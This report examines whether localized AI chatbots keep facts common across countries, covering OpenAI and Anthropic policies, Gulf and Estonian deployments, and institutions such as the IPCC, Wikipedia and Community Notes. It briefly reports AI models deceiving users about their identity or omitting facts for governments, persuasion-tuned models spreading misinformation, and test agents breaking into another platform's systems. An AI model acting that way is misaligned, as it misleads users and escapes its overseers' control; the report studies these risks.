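| Both | 57.5 | 70.0 | 53.6 |

They describe the loss of accuracy as mild, but for Gemma the two methods together removed about one correct answer in eight, and the prompt alone lowered accuracy as much as steering alone. The averages don't show which facts the models got wrong, so it's unclear whether the errors had anything to do with the countries' values. All three models are small, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may lose less accuracy. Anyone who adapts a model to a culture, even with a prompt, should check that it hasn't become worse at unrelated facts.

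### OpenAI's promise about localized facts

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) promised that localization could affect a model's language or tone, but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". This promise is ambitious because "balance" covers which facts an answer selects and emphasises, which is the most demanding level of sharing facts.

The promise covers only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as the ordinary version of ChatGPT. It also has an exception that the announcement doesn't state next to it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows localization to override the company's more important principles where this "relates to legal compliance". Organisations that buy ChatGPT subscriptions, and developers who build their own apps on OpenAI's models, don't have to follow the principle at all:

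| OpenAI product | No use for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation | No change to the facts through localization | Disclosure of what the law removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for consumers | Required | Promised, except for legal compliance | Promised |
| ChatGPT subscriptions for organisations | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Other companies' apps | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |

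When the law requires an omission in consumer ChatGPT, OpenAI promises to tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. OpenAI also promises to identify anything it has added. This is much better than a silent omission, but it doesn't preserve the balance of facts. If a country bans the "promotion" of homosexuality, for example, an answer on same-sex marriage could include the arguments against it and a notice in place of the arguments in favour.

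Whether users can still get facts from a chatbot depends largely on how narrowly OpenAI applies such laws. A ban on promotion need not stop the chatbot from reporting that 38 countries allow same-sex marriage, since that is a fact and not a recommendation. But if it refuses every question on the subject, it withholds facts as well as arguments.

The Model Spec's rule on objectivity creates another problem. By default, ChatGPT should describe the significant views on a disputed question and give each one attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". The rule doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. If it is the acceptance of people in the user's country, the case for same-sex marriage would take up most of the answer in Sweden and almost none of it in Nigeria. If it is worldwide acceptance, Swedes and Nigerians would get the same answer, but it wouldn't reflect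 the debate in either country. The simplest solution would be to drop acceptance from the rule and go by the quality of arguments and evidence.

Outside the consumer product, a developer can override the model's default of objectivity. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so without telling the user about the instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as another default that explicit instructions can override. OpenAI pledges never to use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products. That pledge doesn't mention training, which can slant answers just as well, so users of a localized ChatGPT have to rely on the broader promise about facts.

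On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced this version of the Model Spec with one that has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model may still take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. A new section covers how to follow social norms, which could give local customs more influence. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the basic commitments, which contain the exception for legal compliance, hadn't changed. OpenAI also now puts more emphasis on obeying applicable laws when it explains the purpose of its unbreakable rules. A government that wants different answers can therefore still get them by passing a law.

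A model may not follow even a well-written rule. In OpenAI's tests, the later GPT-5 models complied with the Model Spec at rates in the mid-to-high 80s per cent. The company has since released newer models, but it acknowledged in October that its models still didn't fully match the Spec.

### Schools in Estonia and a government in the Gulf

OpenAI's February announcement gave one example of localization, a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. It is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to schools and universities, so it appears to be among the organisational subscriptions that are exempt from the promise about facts. Students can compare its answers with those of the ordinary ChatGPT, but they have little reason to when doing homework.

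The Estonian pilot also shows why "balance of facts" needs a definition. A curriculum is a selection of facts, and few people would call it a distortion that an Estonian one spends more time on Estonia than another country's would. It makes more sense to compare how the local and global versions answer the same question.

A good test would be the question of how Estonia became part of the Soviet Union in 1940. Estonian schools teach that it was an occupation, while Russian officials say Estonia joined voluntarily. Any version of ChatGPT should report that Soviet troops were already in the country when the election took place, and that the authorities had barred nearly all opposition candidates. It should do so in Russian as well as Estonian, since many students in Estonia speak Russian at home.

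On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the Semafor article *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a more controversial project. OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company whose chairman is the brother of the president of the United Arab Emirates, on a ChatGPT for the country's government. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project told Semafor that the UAE hoped the chatbot would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

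OpenAI planned to make the Emirati version by fine-tuning, because retraining a whole model would cost too much. The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE and show notices where Emirati law prohibits certain content. In Albergotti's example, a user who asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might see a message that the request violates the law.

The promise about facts doesn't clearly protect anyone who uses the government's version. The main limits on that version would be the ones that apply to all of OpenAI's products, including the ban on using its models for manipulation. Whether a chatbot that favours the monarchy manipulates people depends on how it does so. If it presents the government's case and says whose case it is, it resembles an official spokesperson. But if it answers a factual question about political prisoners without mentioning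 them, it deceives people who may not know that anyone tuned it.

Who uses a ministry's chatbot also matters. Civil servants who draft letters with it know whom they work for, but a foreign worker who asks it about labour law may take its answer as the complete truth.

OpenAI has a financial interest in saying yes. MGX, an Emirati investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in 2025, and Albergotti writes that Abu Dhabi could be important in helping OpenAI raise more money. Albergotti also doubts that governments can control AI as tightly as they controlled social media, partly because people can run open models on their own devices. Open models may help determined users, but most people use whichever chatbot is easiest to access.

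It is unclear whether the government has received its tuned ChatGPT, but cooperation with OpenAI has grown in other ways. On 2 November 2026, Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with the company, covering government services, energy, investment and education, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. The emirate also began a pilot in which AI helps check applications to import food, while officials make the final decisions. A task like this could separate facts from values fairly well. If an importer declares a shipment halal, the religious rule is a local choice, but what the food contains is the same in every country.

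### Anthropic's approach

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. Mowshowitz points out that the constitution puts more emphasis on character and virtue, while OpenAI's Model Spec consists mainly of rules for action. The rules make it easier for outsiders to hold OpenAI to its word. If a localized ChatGPT leaves out a fact, users can point to the rule it broke, whereas with Claude they more often have to argue that it showed poor judgement.

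In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be even-handed by default, like a judge or civil servant who serves people with opposing views. Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and usually keep its own opinions to itself. But it should also avoid false balance and state clear evidence plainly, even when some people won't like it. On same-sex marriage, Claude would report what the Dutch registers show without hedging, and set out both sides on whether the state should allow such marriages. A deployer can change the default and have Claude argue for one side.

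The two companies differ more on honesty. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to hide that it is based on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved reply is that it isn't sure and is "just a bot named Fred". Anthropic also lets a deployer give Claude another name and have it keep quiet about which model it is, but Claude should not deny being Claude. More generally, a deployer can restrict the subjects Claude discusses but can't have it deceive users in ways that harm their interests. A government that deployed Claude could therefore keep it from discussing political prisoners, but could not have it claim there were none.

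This protects factual statements more strongly than it protects the selection of facts. It also has a limit much like OpenAI's, because the constitution covers Anthropic's general models but not necessarily those trained for special purposes, which could include a government version.

In 2025 Anthropic published a test of even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair taking opposite sides of a political issue. It checks, for example, whether Claude writes an equally good essay for each side. The topics come mostly from American politics, so a good score is weak evidence of how Claude would handle a dispute between Nigerian Christians and Muslims. Two answers can also be equally well written but both leave out the same inconvenient fact.

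### National models that publish their choices

A country can instead build its own model. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with details of its training data and methods. The developers wrote a charter that draws on Swiss political traditions such as consensus and neutrality. In post-training, another model used the charter to score possible answers to controversial questions, and Apertus learned to prefer the higher-scoring ones. A model that follows the charter should be able to report, for example, that 64 per cent of Swiss voters approved same-sex marriage in a 2021 referendum, and to explain both sides without campaigning for either.

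Researchers can check what Apertus had a chance to learn because its training data are open. If it gave a wrong answer about the children of same-sex couples, they could search the data for the relevant studies. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do that for ChatGPT or Claude.

One of the Swiss developers' ethical choices also affects which facts the model knows. They left out text from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it, even when the request came after someone had copied the text. Many news publishers make such requests, so the model has probably learned less from professional journalism. Retrieval could fill some gaps if publishers allowed it.

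Many national and regional models are less independent than Apertus. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, makes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asia by further training other developers' models, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. This is far cheaper than training a model from scratch, and it makes the models better at languages such as Thai and Indonesian. But a model built this way can inherit facts, omissions and preferences from an American or Chinese company's model, as Humain's Arabic model could from MiniMax's.

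A regional model can't simply adopt the region's values either, because countries within a region can disagree. Thailand has allowed same-sex marriage since January 2025. Brunei's criminal code provides for death by stoning for sex between men, though the government has said it won't carry out the sentence. A chatbot for both countries could leave the moral question to its users, but it would still have to tell them the law, because a same-sex Thai couple planning a holiday in Brunei needs to know it.

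## Institutions that try to keep facts common among people who disagree

A chatbot can tell users in Thailand and Brunei the same law only if someone establishes what the law is and checks that no version of the chatbot has changed it. AI companies now do both jobs, and users have to trust them. Other institutions have spent years keeping a common record for people who distrust one another, on subjects from climate change to the Second World War. They differ in how much they try to keep common and in who makes the final decision.

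### Climate reports that governments approve line by line

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess published research. Scientists write its reports. Governments accept each full report as a whole, but they approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line, and a sentence stays in only if no government maintains an objection to it.

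Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) describes one such session in Berlin, where delegates from 107 countries spent six days on a report about ways to limit climate change. In their draft, scientists stated with high confidence that more than half of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1750, about 1,100 billion tonnes out of 2,000 billion, had occurred in the last 40 years. China questioned the confidence level because estimates for forestry and land use are very uncertain. The final text keeps "high confidence" but gives the share as "about half" and omits the tonnages. This is vaguer than the draft, whose figures work out to 55 per cent, but still true.

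The delegates could not agree on how to group countries. The authors had used four World Bank income groups to show whose emissions were growing. They argued that income affected emissions more than any other indicator they had assessed, and that the alternative groupings would hide how little the poorest countries emit. Opponents, mostly developing countries, replied that income doesn't "capture history", and that sorting countries by income at one point in time biases the results. The opponents also expected negotiators to use the summary in talks on a new climate agreement. The existing treaty gives industrialised countries heavier duties, and a chart showing fast-growing emissions in upper-middle-income countries, including China, could weaken the case for that division.

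After several days the authors offered to keep the word "income" only in a footnote. Carbon Brief's *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* explains that this failed too, and time was short. The delegates deleted four figures, two paragraphs and part of a third. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others then objected even to references pointing readers to the relevant chapters, which were also removed. The full report kept the income groups, though thirteen delegations had their reservations recorded, according to the IPCC's minutes.

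The delegates still shared the same emissions data and terms for expressing confidence, but they couldn't agree on which comparison to show. Line-by-line approval is a good safeguard against false statements, but it does little to prevent omissions. Any government could block a true statement because approval had to be unanimous. Inserting a false one was much harder because the authors checked new wording against the full report. According to Carbon Brief, Ottmar Edenhofer, a German economist who co-chaired the session, wrote afterwards that the authors' involvement had kept the summary consistent with the science.

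Governments can also delay the reports. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (4 December 2026) reported that countries had again put off deciding when to publish the next three reports, after failing to agree at six meetings in a row. According to Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026), some governments want all three in 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others say that tying the science to that review would politicise it, and would accept a date as late as July 2029. Companies release new chatbot models every few months, so they can't wait that long for an agreed text.

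### A map of policies and the values behind them

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, propose a different role for such reports. They reject the idea that politicians can choose the goals and leave scientists to work out the means without making value judgements. Terms such as "risk" and "efficiency" both describe and evaluate, and learning what a policy does can change people's minds about the goal.

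Edenhofer and Kowarsch give the example of a goal to keep global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost. A government taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy, so farmers grow more crops for fuel. If they clear land to do it, emissions may rise instead of fall, and food may become more expensive. Someone who learns this might add food security to the goals, or even reconsider the 2°C limit. Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want scientists to map several policy paths, each with its side effects, its uncertainties and the values it assumes. Politicians and the public then choose among the paths, and scientists need to agree only on whether each one is soundly described.

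This approach suits AI systems with different values. A Brazilian chatbot and an Indian one could recommend different energy policies but describe the same consequences for each policy, including those that count against their own recommendations. This would also keep more facts shared than a list of agreed statements could, because the map specifies which side effects an answer has to mention.

Someone still has to choose the paths, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch acknowledge the danger in this, quoting the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power". They would involve policymakers and other affected groups in the choice, which gives governments some of their influence back. The 2014 report had already partly followed this approach, and the Berlin session broke down over a chart of past emissions, not over future policies. Edenhofer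 and Kowarsch note that many governments don't want anyone to evaluate their past actions. A map of options may help people who disagree about what to do next, but it doesn't settle who caused the problem.

### Wikipedia's neutrality rule and the Croatian edition

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, which volunteers write separately but under shared standards. The most important standard is the neutral point of view, which requires articles to represent the significant views in reliable published sources in proportion to their prominence in those sources. The English edition's policy adds that a view's popularity among editors or the general public doesn't count. OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT was less clear, because it based the attention a view received partly on its "acceptance" without specifying by whom.

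Each language edition of Wikipedia elects its own administrators, who can delete pages and block users. From about 2011, a small group of nationalists used these powers to control the Croatian edition. They reversed other people's edits and blocked editors who objected. The article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp where Croatia's fascist Ustasha regime murdered tens of thousands of Serbs, Jews and Roma, described it as a collection and labour camp. Croatian newspapers exposed the problem in 2013, and the education minister advised students not to use the site, but the group stayed in charge until about 2020.

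The neutrality rule applied throughout, but the people who interpreted it also decided which sources were reliable and who could take part. An editor who cited a respected historian could be overruled and have their account blocked. In 2020 volunteers from other Wikimedia projects helped end this by banning one of the leading administrators from all Wikimedia projects. Croatian editors chose new administrators and began to correct the articles. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the servers, published an outside assessment that confirmed the capture.

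The Serbian edition is of similar age and size and faced similar pressure, but largely escaped. Zarine Kharazian and colleagues interviewed members of both communities. They suggest that the Croatian edition was an attractive target, was slow to let newcomers into positions of authority, and relied on personal relationships more than formal procedures. Interviews about two cases can't establish general rules, but the findings suggest that a company that lets each country run its own version of a chatbot should avoid giving one local group control over both the content and the complaints.

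Wikipedia's openness made the repair possible. Anyone could read the Croatian articles, see every past change and compare them with the Serbian and Bosnian ones, which most Croatian speakers can understand. Nobody outside the company that runs a chatbot can check its answers this way, because it generates a new answer each time and the conversations are private.

### Community Notes: scoring agreement across a divide

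In the Community Notes system on the social network X, volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system selects notes that get high ratings from people who usually disagree. If it selected the notes with the highest average rating, the larger or more active political camp would decide which notes appear.

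*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, a 2026 paper on the system, gives the formula that predicts how rater u will rate note n:

Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a viewpoint axis, so their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness apart from these effects. X shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40.

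The software adjusts the values of all these terms until they predict the existing ratings as well as possible. The axis comes from who tends to agree with whom, without anyone being labeled as left or right.

Suppose that μ is 0.1, that all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and that those on one side have f_u = 1 and those on the other have f_u = −1. Two notes have many ratings each:

| | Note A | Note B |
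|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, i_n | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Viewpoint, f_n | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Predicted rating from the first side | 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Predicted rating from the second side | 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.0 |
| Share of raters from the first side | 50% | 90% |
| Average rating | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Shown on X? | Yes | No |

Note B has the higher average only because most of its raters share its viewpoint. The formula attributes part of their high ratings to that agreement, which leaves the note with a helpfulness of 0.3.

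A good note also needs plenty of ratings. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the system in effect starts every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness, to prevent a few friends from pushing a note through. If a note's helpfulness would eventually settle at s, its score after k real ratings is roughly:

Score = s × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

Note A, with s = 0.5, would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40, while a note with s = 0.45 would need 72. The paper examines 529,847 hidden notes that failed only the helpfulness threshold in the main model. About a third of them, 178,783, would qualify if they received enough further ratings of the same quality.

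The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that X had shown fewer than 10 per cent of the roughly 1.7 million Community Notes it studied from January 2021 to March 2025. Notes that did appear in 2025 took an average of 14 days. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that attaching a note cut later reposts by about 46 per cent, but cut reposts over the post's whole life by only about 12 per cent, because most of the spread had already happened.

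The notes that X shows seem to be fairly accurate, at least on medicine. In 2024 Matthew Allen and colleagues checked 205 notes about Covid-19 vaccines and judged 97.5 per cent of them entirely accurate. That figure doesn't measure how many accurate notes stayed hidden. A note that reports an embarrassing fact about one side may never win that side's approval, so the system gives each side something close to a veto, much as unanimity did in Berlin.

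The single axis may also be too simple to describe the disagreements. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) tests this by refitting the model with two. A note about Kashmir, for instance, could divide raters by nationality instead of by their views on taxes or immigration. A system with one axis could then mistake agreement between left-wing and right-wing Indians for agreement across nationalities.

AI now also writes some notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) compares human-written and AI-written notes with collaborative ones, which go through several versions. AI could help reduce the delays by drafting notes sooner, as long as people with different views still rate them, but it can't do much about the missing ratings.

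### Borders that depend on where the user is

Online maps have for years shown different borders and place names to users in different countries. In 2020 the Washington Post reported that Google Maps showed users in India a solid border around all of Kashmir, while users elsewhere saw dotted lines marking a dispute. Crimea had a solid border for users in Russia and a dotted one for most others. Since February 2025, Google has labelled the Gulf of Mexico "Gulf of America" for users in the United States, kept the old name for users in Mexico and shown both names to everyone else.

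Governments can require such changes. In India, publishing a map of the country that doesn't match the official one is a crime punishable by up to six months in prison. Google can obey the law in each country and still use the same roads, rivers and satellite pictures everywhere. But it doesn't tell Indian users on the map that people abroad see a different border. OpenAI's policy for the consumer version of ChatGPT is better in this respect, since OpenAI promises a notice when it removes something to comply with the law.

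A single map can also show a dispute without taking sides. A map in the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) uses a dotted line for the Line of Control, which separates Indian and Pakistani forces in Kashmir. A note explains that the two countries agreed on this line but have not agreed on the region's final status. Readers in either country can learn from the map which side controls which territory. Chatbots have more room for such explanations than a map, although in tests their answers have often changed with the language used.

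Outsiders can monitor the differences because they are visible. In 2016 Gary Soeller and colleagues described MapWatch, a system that requested the same pieces of Google's and Bing's maps as if from many countries and compared the images. It required only internet connections that appeared to be in those countries, and no permission from either company.

### Two scientific panels on AI

Governments have also created two bodies to give them a common account of AI. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* was an interim version, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest one, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 governments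 and international organisations. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to manage them, but doesn't recommend policies.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader remit. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI every year. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants, and no country may have more than two, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. They serve in a personal capacity, and their findings don't need UN approval. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Bengio also co-chairs this panel,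 with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, so the two bodies are not fully independent checks on each other.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares the UN's AI panel with the IPCC. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in who joined. Wealthier countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments do not approve the panel's reports line by line, but the resolution that created it is vague about its procedures. The panel's independence from companies is less certain, since four of its 40 members have their main job at a large American technology firm.

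The panel works much faster than the IPCC. It published its preliminary report in July 2026, five months after its members took office. In September it published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief as an "advance unedited version". By November the panel had published another brief, on how countries can build up their AI capacity, and its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027. Working this fast means that fewer people review each text. The July report represents a "broad consensus", and panel members don't have to endorse every point.

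The July report warns that AI can weaken the "shared reality" that public trust and democratic debate depend on. One concern is "synthetic consensus", which means using AI to make it look as if many people agree. The report also cites research on models tuned for persuasion. Between 15 and 40 per cent of the models' claims were probably misinformation, but these claims persuaded people as well as true ones did.

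A panel that avoids recommendations can still make contested choices. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the report defines AI without mentioning the people who develop it, and argues that this attempt at neutrality is itself political. The definition does describe AI as "machine systems" that "perceive, learn and act". But other parts of the report assign responsibility to people, such as the statement that persuasion by AI is "engineered, not inevitable" and depends on developers' choices. The criticism is fair about the definition, which lawmakers may copy without the rest, but less fair about the report as a whole.

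### Who could check a localized chatbot?

None of these institutions currently checks whether all versions of a chatbot give the same facts. Each has a method that could help, though most would need powers they don't have:

| Method | Possible use for localized AI | Power it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line approval by governments | A short list of statements that all versions must make | Governments' agreement not to punish companies for making them |
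| Maps of policy paths | The consequences that advice on a policy must mention | A say in which paths count |
| Wikipedia's open editing | Sources for answers, and a public record of corrections | Authority to remove local groups that capture a version |
| Ratings across a viewpoint divide | Warnings about misleading answers | Access to real answers, and raters from every side |
| Comparison from many locations | Detection of facts that change by country | Accounts in each country, and protection from blocking or prosecution |
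| A scientific panel | Reference answers on technical subjects | Independence from the companies and governments concerned |

Comparison from many locations is the easiest to start. Auditors could ask ChatGPT the same narrow questions from inside 20 countries, in each local language, and look for conflicting answers. They would need a lot of questions. If a version gets 1 per cent of all factual questions wrong, the chance that a random sample of n questions includes at least one of its errors is:

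Chance of detection = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

It takes 299 questions to raise this to 95 per cent. Random questions would mostly concern subjects that no government cares about, so auditors should concentrate on elections, wars, minorities and the law. They should also repeat each question, since chatbots often vary their answers, and have native speakers check the wording. The UN panel's July report cites a machine translation in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which "intravenous antibiotics" became "intravenous insecticides".

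A comparison doesn't show which of two conflicting answers is right, so the auditors also need reference answers. A scientific panel could write these for medicine or climate, but the UN panel is a poor choice for most other subjects because its members are experts on AI and have no special authority on who won an election or how many people died in a famine. Historians, lawyers and statisticians would have to write those answers, with their sources open to challenge as Wikipedia's are.

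Any government or group should be able to add a question, and none should be able to veto one, which is the reverse of the rule in Berlin. China could ask about American drone strikes, the United States about Tiananmen Square, and a gay rights group about prison sentences for same-sex relationships. Experts would check that each question had a factual answer and defined any loaded words. The collection would be long and some of its questions would be hostile, but nobody could keep an embarrassing fact out of it. This would help most with omissions, which unanimous approval encourages.

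Ratings by people who usually disagree could then catch problems that the question-writers missed. If users from opposing sides both find an answer misleading, auditors should investigate. An answer that only one side objects to could still be false, so the ratings would work better for flagging problems than for deciding what is true. The raters would also need to come from several countries, because both political camps within one country may accept the same national myth.

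Access is the greatest obstacle. Outsiders can test a public chatbot, but they can't log in to one that a ministry runs for its own staff. The American purchasing rules show that a customer can insist on the right to test a model, but a government that has asked for slanted answers has no reason to let outsiders test it. The company that supplies the model could make independent tests a condition of sale and withdraw any version that fails, though it would risk losing the customer. Wikimedia volunteers had an easier task in Croatia because they could read every article and had no contract to lose, and it still took them most of a decade.
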